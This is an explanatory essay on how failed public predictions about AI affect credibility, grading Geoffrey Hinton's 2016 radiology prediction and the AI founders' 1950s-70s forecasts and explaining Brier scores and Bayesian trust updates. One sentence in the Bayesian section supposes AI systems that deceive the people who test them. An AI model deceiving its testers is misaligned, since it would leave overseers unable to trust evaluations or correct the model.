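# Reputational costs of failed public predictions about AI capabilities and risks

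## What counts as a public prediction about AI, and what being wrong can cost

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how well machines would do by 2000 in the conversation test now called the Turing test. Many of the predicted dates have passed. Some of the events happened late or have not happened, others happened sooner than sceptics expected, and in quite a few cases people still argue about whether the prediction failed. People whose predictions fail can lose trust, influence or money, and fear of that loss can affect what experts are willing to say.

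*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, meaning that someone who believes the statement should expect to see different things from someone who does not. This very broad definition includes flat claims that AI is impossible and conditional predictions, which state what will happen if a given condition holds. A dated claim is a narrower category, a public statement that something will or will not happen by a stated time. A statement needs more than a date to qualify. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study the paper carefully to work out what would count as one.

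### Capability, adoption and danger

Predictions about AI differ in what they are about:

- A capability claim is about what an AI system will be able to do. Turing's estimate, which Armstrong and colleagues give as a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, is one.
- An adoption claim is about how far people will use AI, or how far it will replace people in practice. Armstrong and colleagues cite one from 2011: within a decade, AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions.
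- A danger warning is a claim that AI may cause a stated harm, with or without a date or a probability. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

People often confuse predictions about what AI will be able to do with predictions about its effects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then widely used products include it; then it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as systems that can do most economically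 valuable work at least as well as humans. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Experts can expect a very long gap between capability and effect. In a 2023 survey that they cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

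No one knows how long AI adoption will lag behind capability. Productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But the distinction matters when judging a prediction, because an unchanged job market is poor evidence against a claim about capability. High test scores are likewise poor evidence for a claim about adoption.

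### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

The same sentence about the future can also be doing different jobs. The UN's climate science panel had to sort this out for its own field, and IPCC (2007) has a usable set of definitions. A forecast indicates the outcome that its author considers most likely. A scenario is a coherent and plausible description of one possible future, with no likelihood attached. (Armstrong and colleagues use "scenario" for a kind of conditional prediction, so the word needs some care.)

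In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of warning in the US intelligence agencies, Proctor (2024) describes a warning as an explicit communication meant to persuade decision-makers and bring them to a decision. Proctor says warning calls for attention to possibilities over probabilities, whereas analysts usually settle on the most likely outcome. On this view, someone can be right to warn loudly of an event they think will probably not happen.

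The verdict on a prediction can depend on the standard a reader applies. In one case study, Armstrong and colleagues assessed Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would develop. They judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what would necessarily happen.

Publications often mix predictions with other material. *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of how superhuman AI might arrive, is one example. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wrote what they thought most likely on the most important points, but had to fill in many details they knew were unlikely. A reader who wants to check the story against events therefore first has to know which parts were forecasts and which were added to fill out the story.

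Warnings also tend to turn into forecasts as other people repeat them. Coxon's sentence was about what AI developers believe could happen. Two days later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), whose full title ends "by 2030". The next day, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial in the opinion outlet Issues & Insights, opened with "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" and put Coxon's name under it. The editorial gives the original wording further down, but a reader in 2031 who remembers only the shorter version will remember a bolder claim than Coxon made.

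### Two ways to be wrong

Weather and flood forecasters sort the results of their warnings into four boxes, which Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* and EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?* both set out:

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned of it | Hit | False alarm |
| Nobody warned of it | Missed event | Correct negative |

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur. A missed event is one that occurs without a warning, or after someone has dismissed the possibility. Sceptics who say that AI will not be able to do something for decades risk the second error.

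Suppose a river authority issues ten flood warnings. Floods follow four of them, and one more flood arrives with no warning. The authority has detected four floods out of five, and six of its ten warnings were false alarms. It could avoid most of those false alarms by warning only when it is nearly sure, but then it would probably miss more floods. At a given level of skill, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

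This carries over to AI only in part, because nobody can build up a long record of predicting human extinction, as a river authority can with its own predictions. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom Marcus quotes, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If the true chance is exactly 10%, there is a 90% chance that his warning will count as a false alarm even though his estimate was sound, and a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to credit him.

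Predictions can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry planned around. A warning could instead help prevent the harm it predicts. If developers add safeguards because of the warning and the harm never comes, it looks like a false alarm to anyone who checks only the outcome.

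### What a date stands for

A single year in a headline usually stands in for a spread of possibilities. Take an invented researcher who expects AI to cause a major accident, say a week-long failure of a national power grid, and who spreads her belief like this:

| When the accident first happens | Her probability |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% |
| 2029 | 15% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 25% (5% for each year) |
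| After 2035, or never | 20% |

The mode is the most likely date, here 2028. The median is the date with half the probability before it, here the middle of 2030. An outcome range is an interval of values or dates. For example, she could say "between 2028 and 2035" and expect to be right 70% of the time. A probability range is an interval of chances for one event. Her table gives a 30% chance of an accident by the end of 2028, but if she is not very confident in that figure, she might say "20 to 40%".

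If she tells a journalist that 2028 is the most likely year, she is telling the truth, even though by her own numbers there is an 80% chance that the accident will not happen that year. If she tells another journalist some months later that her median is 2030, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back by two years, though she has not changed her mind. Something similar happened with *AI 2027*. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that The Washington Post compared its old modal year with a newer median, but admits that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

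Probability ranges are ambiguous because they can describe one person's doubt or a disagreement between people. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. If AI solved one by then, that would not prove the experts who answered 30% wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. A series of forecasts is needed to judge a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

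Many public predictions give a date but no clear probability, such as Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that phrases such as "we expect" sound like a probability above 50%, but that not all of Anthropic's statements read that way.

### Credibility, and how to see it fall

Most people cannot check a claim about AI for themselves. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* makes the general point that people may have to work out whom to trust before they can work out what is true. Credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker is both knowledgeable and honest. This definition goes back to research at Yale in the 1950s, and *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* summarises its two parts as expertness and trustworthiness.

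Critics question both the knowledge and the honesty of people who make predictions about AI. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, calls the industry's frightening predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Audiences make these problems worse because they tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. Our invented researcher might therefore gain credibility today by leaving out the table and just saying "2028", then lose it in January 2029 if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

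A reputational cost is a loss of credibility, influence, money or access that a failed prediction causes. There are four signs of such a loss, but each is hard to trace to one particular prediction.

1. Trust ratings fall. Pollsters can measure this directly, but ratings move for many reasons. *There is not one public* describes a study of 68 countries in which perceptions of scientists varied with politics, culture and wealth. In another study that it covers, the link between scientists' perceived competence and support for their research depended on the topic. If trust in AI researchers drops in the year that a famous date passes, layoffs or an election campaign might explain the drop just as well.
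2. Audiences ignore later advice. They also ignore good advice from people who have been right. The warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine were correct and early, according to The Cipher Brief's *why correct intelligence often fails*, and companies acted on them, yet governments held back their most consequential sanctions until Russian troops had crossed the border. Inaction after a warning is therefore weak evidence that an earlier false alarm did the damage.
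3. The speaker, or the speaker's field, loses money or access, such as grants or invitations to advise governments. Sarma and colleagues list several things that could bring on another "AI winter", a period when research slows down: a technical plateau, tight credit, a shortage of computing power, public backlash, regulation. Several of these could cut funding without any failed prediction. The money can also move the other way. Marcus thinks that the people he calls "Doomers" have misjudged the danger for a decade, and he also thinks that they have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars.
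4. Opponents cite the failure. This is the easiest sign to find, and probably the weakest evidence of an actual loss. Opponents would often have objected anyway, and a hostile article does not show that any reader changed their mind.

### Who pays

The failed predictions cited in the articles that attack Coxon's warning were all made by other people, and none was about AI. Jones cites Bill Gates, who said in 2004 that spam email would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk, who promised fifteen years ago that a man would be on Mars within ten years. Issues & Insights cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of mass starvation and President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade.

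A failed prediction can have an individual cost, which falls on the person who made it, and a shared cost, which falls on everyone an audience associates with that person. That group may include colleagues, an employer, a whole profession, or anyone who warns of disaster. Ball's complaint concerns a shared cost because it covers people who work in AI in general. Much of Marcus's complaint does too, although he also defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts part of what Coxon reported.

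Speakers have a bad incentive to announce a dramatic date, because they get the attention and other people share the reputational damage if it passes quietly. Caution protects researchers only partly, because people can still respond to someone who has never named a year by listing others' failed predictions.

The researcher with the table is in roughly that position. She thinks the accident is slightly more likely than not to happen by the end of 2030, and gives a one in five chance that it will happen after 2035 or never. She could say that it may happen soon, name 2028, give a 30% chance by the end of that year, or say "between 2028 and 2035". She could also make the warning conditional on something such as grid operators handing control to AI systems, or keep quiet until she knows more. If she speaks and nothing happens, people may be less willing to listen to her and her colleagues next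 time, but keeping quiet would leave nobody the chance to prepare if the grid fails. What should a person who expects serious harm at an uncertain date say in public?

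## How to judge whether a prediction failed and how much trust it should cost

After a prediction's date passes, other people decide whether it failed and how much less to believe the speaker next time. These judgements are separate, because a speaker can miss a date badly and still be worth listening to, and someone who only guessed can be right.

Six steps are enough to grade most predictions:

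1. Find the exact words and the date, from a recording if there is one. People who repeat a prediction often drop the hedges.
2. Split the claim into capability, adoption and consequence. A consequence is what follows once people use the system, such as lost jobs or an accident.
3. Fix a test for each part, if possible before looking at what happened. Most vague predictions pass some reasonable test and fail another.
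4. Record the outcome at the deadline. "Unclear" is an acceptable entry.
5. Measure lateness as well as truth, by dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait. If someone in 2020 predicts an event for 2025 and it happens in 2030, the ratio is 2. If the event still has not happened, the ratio so far is only a minimum. (The authors of *AI 2027* grade their scenario with a related measure, the pace of progress.)
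6. Ask who picked the example, and from what. A prediction that is famous for failing is a poor guide to how often its author fails.

### What Hinton said in 2016

The most cited failed prediction about AI and jobs is probably Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks led to today's AI. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he gave the advice at the 2016 conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence.

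A trainee radiologist's essay in The New Republic has one of the fuller printed versions of Hinton's prediction. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Many retellings of Hinton's prediction leave out the ten years or change them. *Geoffrey Hinton*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI's collection of failed predictions, lists 2021 as the predicted date and marks the case closed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, wrote "10 at most", which turns Hinton's admission that it could take longer into a firm limit. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes him as predicting that AI would do everything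 radiologists can do, a much bigger claim than he made.

Hinton's own memory is not much better. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June, he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. He said he had not thought of it as a public statement because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". But Hinton said it on stage, next to two other well-known AI researchers. The economist Joshua Gans was there and has posted the video. Hinton may well have said it at a hospital too.

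So there are two deadlines to check, the five years Hinton confidently expected and the ten he thought possible. The second passed in the autumn of 2026.

### Whether AI became better at reading scans

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, from his prescription, that people should stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depended on hospitals, regulators and patients, which were outside it.

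Even the capability part needs a more exact test, because "do better than radiologists" could mean several things. On the narrowest reading, the prediction came true in one year instead of the predicted five, a lateness ratio of 0.2. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

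A model that beats radiologists at detecting one finding in a prepared test is still far from being able to read scans in their place. Most of the models that followed could look for only one condition in one type of image. Mousa also reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Developers tend to train and test models on clear, unambiguous images, but radiologists also have to read blurry ones. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

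In September 2026, close to the ten-year mark, researchers from the Chinese company Alibaba and a Zhejiang University hospital published a broader test. Their system, RADAR, checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings. They compared it with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, and its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of them, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). According to the developers' summary, *RADAR*, radiologists who used the system caught about 10% more of the abnormalities. Although the 新智元 headline begins "Hinton was wrong!", these results are the best evidence that he was right. On this test his capability claim came true in ten years, so the lateness ratio is 2 against his first date and 1 against his second.

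General-purpose chatbots have improved very fast at radiology from a low start. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists got 83% right, the trainees 45% and the best model 30%. A second version, which is harder to game, followed in 2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the most accurate model got nearly as many cases right as the radiologists. But the scoring also deducted points for confident errors and gave none for "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758.

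### Whether hospitals needed fewer radiologists

Adoption has grown much more slowly than capability. A 2024 investigation that Mousa cites found that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Regulators set much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has checked. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

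Some people think these rules are now the main obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, but the article disputes his view. If Katz is right, a grader who looked only at hospital practice would miss an existing capability.

Wide adoption doesn't prove that software works, either. By 2010, doctors used an older kind of detection software to help read about 74% of American mammograms, partly because Medicare paid them $7 extra for using it. Yet in one study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that used the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

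The job losses that Hinton's advice implied have not happened. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa gives a lower figure for that year, $520,000, which is still 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists to more than 400 while bringing in over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

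There are a few plausible reasons why better software did not mean fewer doctors:

- Reading images is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time. (A reader who commented on Mousa's article doubted that this is still typical, since many radiologists now work remotely and do little else.)
- Faster and cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.
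- Americans got older, and more of them had health insurance. This would have raised demand for radiologists with or without AI.

Evaluators can also easily pick the wrong statistic. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, compare Hinton's prediction with a shortage of about 600 imaging workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Those workers are radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, but Hinton's advice was about the doctors who interpret the images.

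The grades for the whole prediction look like this:

| Part of the claim | Test | By the end of 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI beats radiologists at spotting one condition in a prepared test | True | True |
| Capability | AI reads a whole abdominal CT scan better than most radiologists | False | True |
| Capability | AI beats radiologists on difficult cases of many kinds, with a penalty for confident errors | False | False on the 2026 test |
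| Adoption | Hospitals let AI read most scans without a doctor | False | False |
| Consequence | Hospitals need fewer radiologists | False | False |

The advice itself was bad. A doctor who started specialist training in 2016 would have finished in about 2022 or 2023, when the specialty was short of doctors.

### "Wrong on timing but not the direction"

In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's summary, he said he had not made clear that he was talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

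This describes the capability claim fairly, but it does not justify the advice, because going from "AI will read images well" to "stop training radiologists" requires an assumption about the rest of the job. Hinton conceded more in the Big Technology interview a year later. He called it a "bad prediction", said he had failed to see that cheaper scans would mean more scans, and admitted he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who did not particularly like people and had taken a job where he only interpreted scans.

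A forecaster who says "right direction, wrong timing" should also have to give a new date, because a prediction without a date can never fail. Hinton gave one in 2023, when he said that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or between 2033 and 2038, according to The New Republic, whose essayist complains that such predictions "can always be updated". Hinton's first date was too early, and his second will have been too late if results like RADAR's extend to other kinds of scan before 2033.

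### What the error cost, and whom

People cite Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists against him. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, a column in the conservative outlet Townhall, Bolt (2026) used it to argue against fears about AI. The essayist in The New Republic found it "telling" that Hinton had moved on from radiologists to warnings about human survival.

There is little sign that Hinton lost access or honours. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and on September 16, 2026, six days after Bolt's column appeared, he spoke at a briefing on AI for US senators. He might have had even more influence without the radiology remark, but this is hard to judge because the Nobel Prize raised his standing for different reasons. No survey seems to have tracked trust in him before and after 2021.

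Hinton's prediction may have hurt other people more than it hurt him. The essayist knows "at least a few people" who chose another career because of predictions like his. This is an anecdote, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, so the effect on the profession was probably small, though it may have been quite large for the people who changed their plans.

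### Why lists of famous failures mislead

The radiology remark is an unusually clear case of a prediction that people know because it failed. In the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, the person asking could offer only this example. Anyone who judged Hinton's record from that sample would have to score him either zero out of one or one out of one.

Lists of failures have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 100 perfectly calibrated forecasters each make ten predictions with 90% confidence. About 900 of the predictions will come true and 100 will fail. A list of those 100 failures would be accurate, but readers would conclude from it that forecasters can't be trusted.

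Real lists make the sample worse in other ways. Overconfident remarks like "completely obvious" are more memorable than careful ones like "30% by 2028", so they are more likely to be included. A compiler can also choose the version of a claim that fails most clearly. Boys Who Cried AI uses the five-year date and grades the prediction mainly by the number of radiologists, though the words it quotes are about whether deep learning would do better than radiologists. Someone collecting false alarms for a website also has no reason to include events that forecasters failed to predict.

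A grader can get a better sample by choosing predictions with a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every dated claim one person made in a given year or every answer to one survey. If that isn't possible, it helps to ask how many predictions the speaker made in total. The same applies to lists of famous successes, where Hinton would also appear for his early work on neural networks.

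### The Brier score

Once a grader has a proper sample of predictions with probabilities, the usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its common form, the grader subtracts 1 from the stated probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

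| Stated chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on each prediction. Suppose three people assign probabilities to the same ten events, and one of the events happens. The person who said 10% every time scores (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. The person who always said 0% scores 0.10, and the person who always said 90% scores 0.73.

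The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A researcher who believes 10% can therefore expect to do worse by saying 30% to get attention, or 1% to seem sensible.

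But a Brier score is a poor measure of how well someone predicts rare events until many such predictions have been scored. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none happens. In that case, a person who said 0% for each gets a perfect score and beats a person who correctly said 10%.

The invented researcher from the power-grid example could get a score every year. She gives an accident a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. If the accident happens in 2030, her scores for the four years are 0.01, 0.09, 0.20 and 0.20. All four scores depend on the same accident, so they are not separate tests.

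Hinton's prediction has no Brier score because he gave no probabilities. If "completely obvious" meant 95% by 2021, he would score 0.90 on any test that AI had not passed by then, but if his remark about ten years means he believed 70%, he would score 0.49. The grader has to choose the probability, which is a good reason for speakers to give numbers.

### How far trust should fall

A Brier score measures how accurate predictions were. A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief given new evidence, to work out how much less to trust the person who made them.

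Suppose a listener thinks every speaker is either informed or uninformed. Any probability an informed speaker gives is correct. An uninformed speaker's warnings contain no information, so the event has a 1% chance whatever the speaker says. The listener starts out believing there is a 50% chance that this speaker is informed.

The speaker now warns of a 10% chance of an accident, and no accident happens. This had a 90% chance of happening if the speaker is informed, and a 99% chance if not. The listener's trust should now be:

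(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.476, or about 48%.

The same sum works for a more confident warning, and for a series of warnings:

| What fails to happen | Chance of this if the speaker is informed | Chance of this if not | Trust falls from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event with a 10% warning | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| One event with a 90% warning | 10% | 99% | 9% |
| Ten independent events, each with a 10% warning | 35% | 90% | 28% |

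One failed 10% warning should hardly reduce trust, and it takes about 24 of them to do as much damage as one failed 90% warning. Successes should count for much more. If the event happens after a 10% warning, trust should rise from 50% to 91%, because the event would otherwise have been so surprising. If nine of ten such warnings fail and one comes true, trust should still rise from 50% to about 81%.

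The listener should still take the next warning into account, despite trusting it less. Before any failures, this listener would put the chance of an accident after a 10% warning at 5.5%, halfway between 10% and 1%. After ten failures, the listener would put it at 3.5%, which may still be enough to justify some preparation if the accident would be serious.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Real audiences may react quite differently from this listener. The calculation describes how they should react, and it depends on several assumptions that are often false.

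The result depends heavily on the 1%. If the listener already thought the event had a 10% chance, a failed 10% warning should not change trust, because both kinds of speaker gave the event the same probability. If the listener had thought 20%, trust should rise slightly, to about 53%, when nothing happens.

The ten warnings also have to be independent. Suppose they all depend on one hidden fact, such as whether a certain type of AI system can deceive the people who test it. If it cannot, all ten warnings fail together and provide no more evidence than one failure, so trust should fall only to 48%. The same is true if the warnings come from ten people repeating one researcher's argument.

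If an informed speaker gives a 90% chance of an accident, and the warning leads people to prevent half of such accidents, the chance of no accident is 55% instead of 10%. If no accident happens, trust in the speaker should then fall to about 36%, not 9%.

How a listener learns of a failure also affects how far trust should fall. Suppose a speaker has made ten independent predictions at 90% confidence, and a listener hears only that at least one failed. Even an informed speaker has a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten, so the listener's trust should fall from 50% to about 39%, much less than if the listener had picked one prediction at random and seen it fail.

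The biggest simplification is the assumption that there are only two kinds of speaker, because many experts know a lot and also exaggerate. Suppose a speaker says 90% when the evidence supports 30%, and the event does not happen. A listener who knows the speaker exaggerates should lower their trust in the speaker's knowledge only to about 41%, but should stop taking the speaker's percentages literally.

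Experts also know more about some things than others. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, said that the people who made these predictions understood computer vision but did not really understand radiology. The error should therefore count most against Hinton's other predictions about jobs. In the Big Technology interview, he said that AI will replace all call centre workers, because cheaper calls will not lead to many more of them. His interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple questions now let their staff spend longer on difficult ones, much the same effect Hinton had missed with radiologists.

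The error should count less against his views on what neural networks will be able to do. It is harder to say how much it should count against his warnings about AI's danger to humanity, because that danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes, which he knows a lot about, and partly on how governments and companies respond, which he may understand no better than he understood hospitals.

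## The founders' predictions of the 1950s to 1970s and the funding cuts that followed

Several founders of AI made big predictions with short deadlines in the 1950s and 1960s, long before Hinton did. They missed most of those deadlines, but the evidence that this made funders lose faith and led to the funding cuts known as an "AI winter" is much weaker than the usual account implies.

### What the founders predicted

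Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped to write the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. In 1957 Simon gave a talk that the two had written together, and predicted four things within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) has long extracts from the version printed in 1958:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
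- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It took 40 years, four times the predicted ten. The win still came sooner than some experts expected. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits he had expected Kasparov to win quite easily.

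In Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview for *Omni*, Simon said that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true on time, and that chess would take 40 years. Deep Blue's win three years later matched that revised date. But Simon had loosened the other predictions. He no longer required the theorem to be new, and he required the music only to be of "aesthetic interest", which he had tested by playing recordings of an Illinois computer's compositions to several musicians. By that test, the music prediction was more or less true when he made it, because the computer was already composing in 1957 and his original talk mentioned that a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting.

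Simon never really backed down from his four predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Simon's other famous prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser, who traced many old forecasts to their sources in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate how bold it was, because Simon also wrote that humans would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some other jobs.

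This defence softens Simon's claim about adoption but not his claim about capability. Comparative advantage determines who does which job, so people would still have jobs in 1980 even if machines were better at every one, because people would do the work where the machines' lead was smallest. Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, quotes another line of Simon's from 1960, that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

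The British mathematician I. J. Good was more careful. Muehlhauser quotes his 1959 guess that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as his date. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not arrive by the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he gave in 1962.

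Good's ranges were also wrong, but he should get some credit for hedging. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his 1965 claim has a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. If Simon's unqualified "will" meant 95%, his chess prediction scores 0.90.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved.

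### The quotation Minsky denied

The most extreme prediction of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would reach genius level a few months later.

According to the histories that Muehlhauser collected, Minsky vehemently denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations in Darrach's article were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office although nobody had demonstrated anything to him. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called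 Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's account is also imperfect evidence. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. Still, Darrach was careless enough that it seems unfair to hold the quotation against Minsky. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) attributes the quotation to Minsky and lists it as a failed prediction, without mentioning the dispute.

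Leaving it out, and taking a generation as 30 years, the main claims did as follows:

| Claim | Deadline | At the deadline | Lateness ratio by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | False | 4 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | False on the original wording | More than 1 |
| Simon and Newell: critics value a computer's music | 1967 | Unclear | Unclear |
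| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | False | At least 6.9 |
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1980 | False | At least 3.3 |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine exists | 2000 | False | At least 1.7 |
| Minsky: AI is "substantially solved" | About 1997 | False | About 2, if it is true now |

### The people who disagreed

Many researchers expected much slower progress. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

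Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one of the sceptics. He said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components performed each function together. He also doubted, in 1963, that simulated networks of nerve cells would give spectacular results within a decade or two. Both judgements look good now. The networks behind modern AI do spread their functions over many components, and they took far longer than two decades to become spectacular. (Shannon was wrong if he meant that the hardware itself had to work this way, because these networks run on digital computers.)

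The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Historians disagree about him, and some say he was badly misinformed and that AI researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the 1965 report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons.

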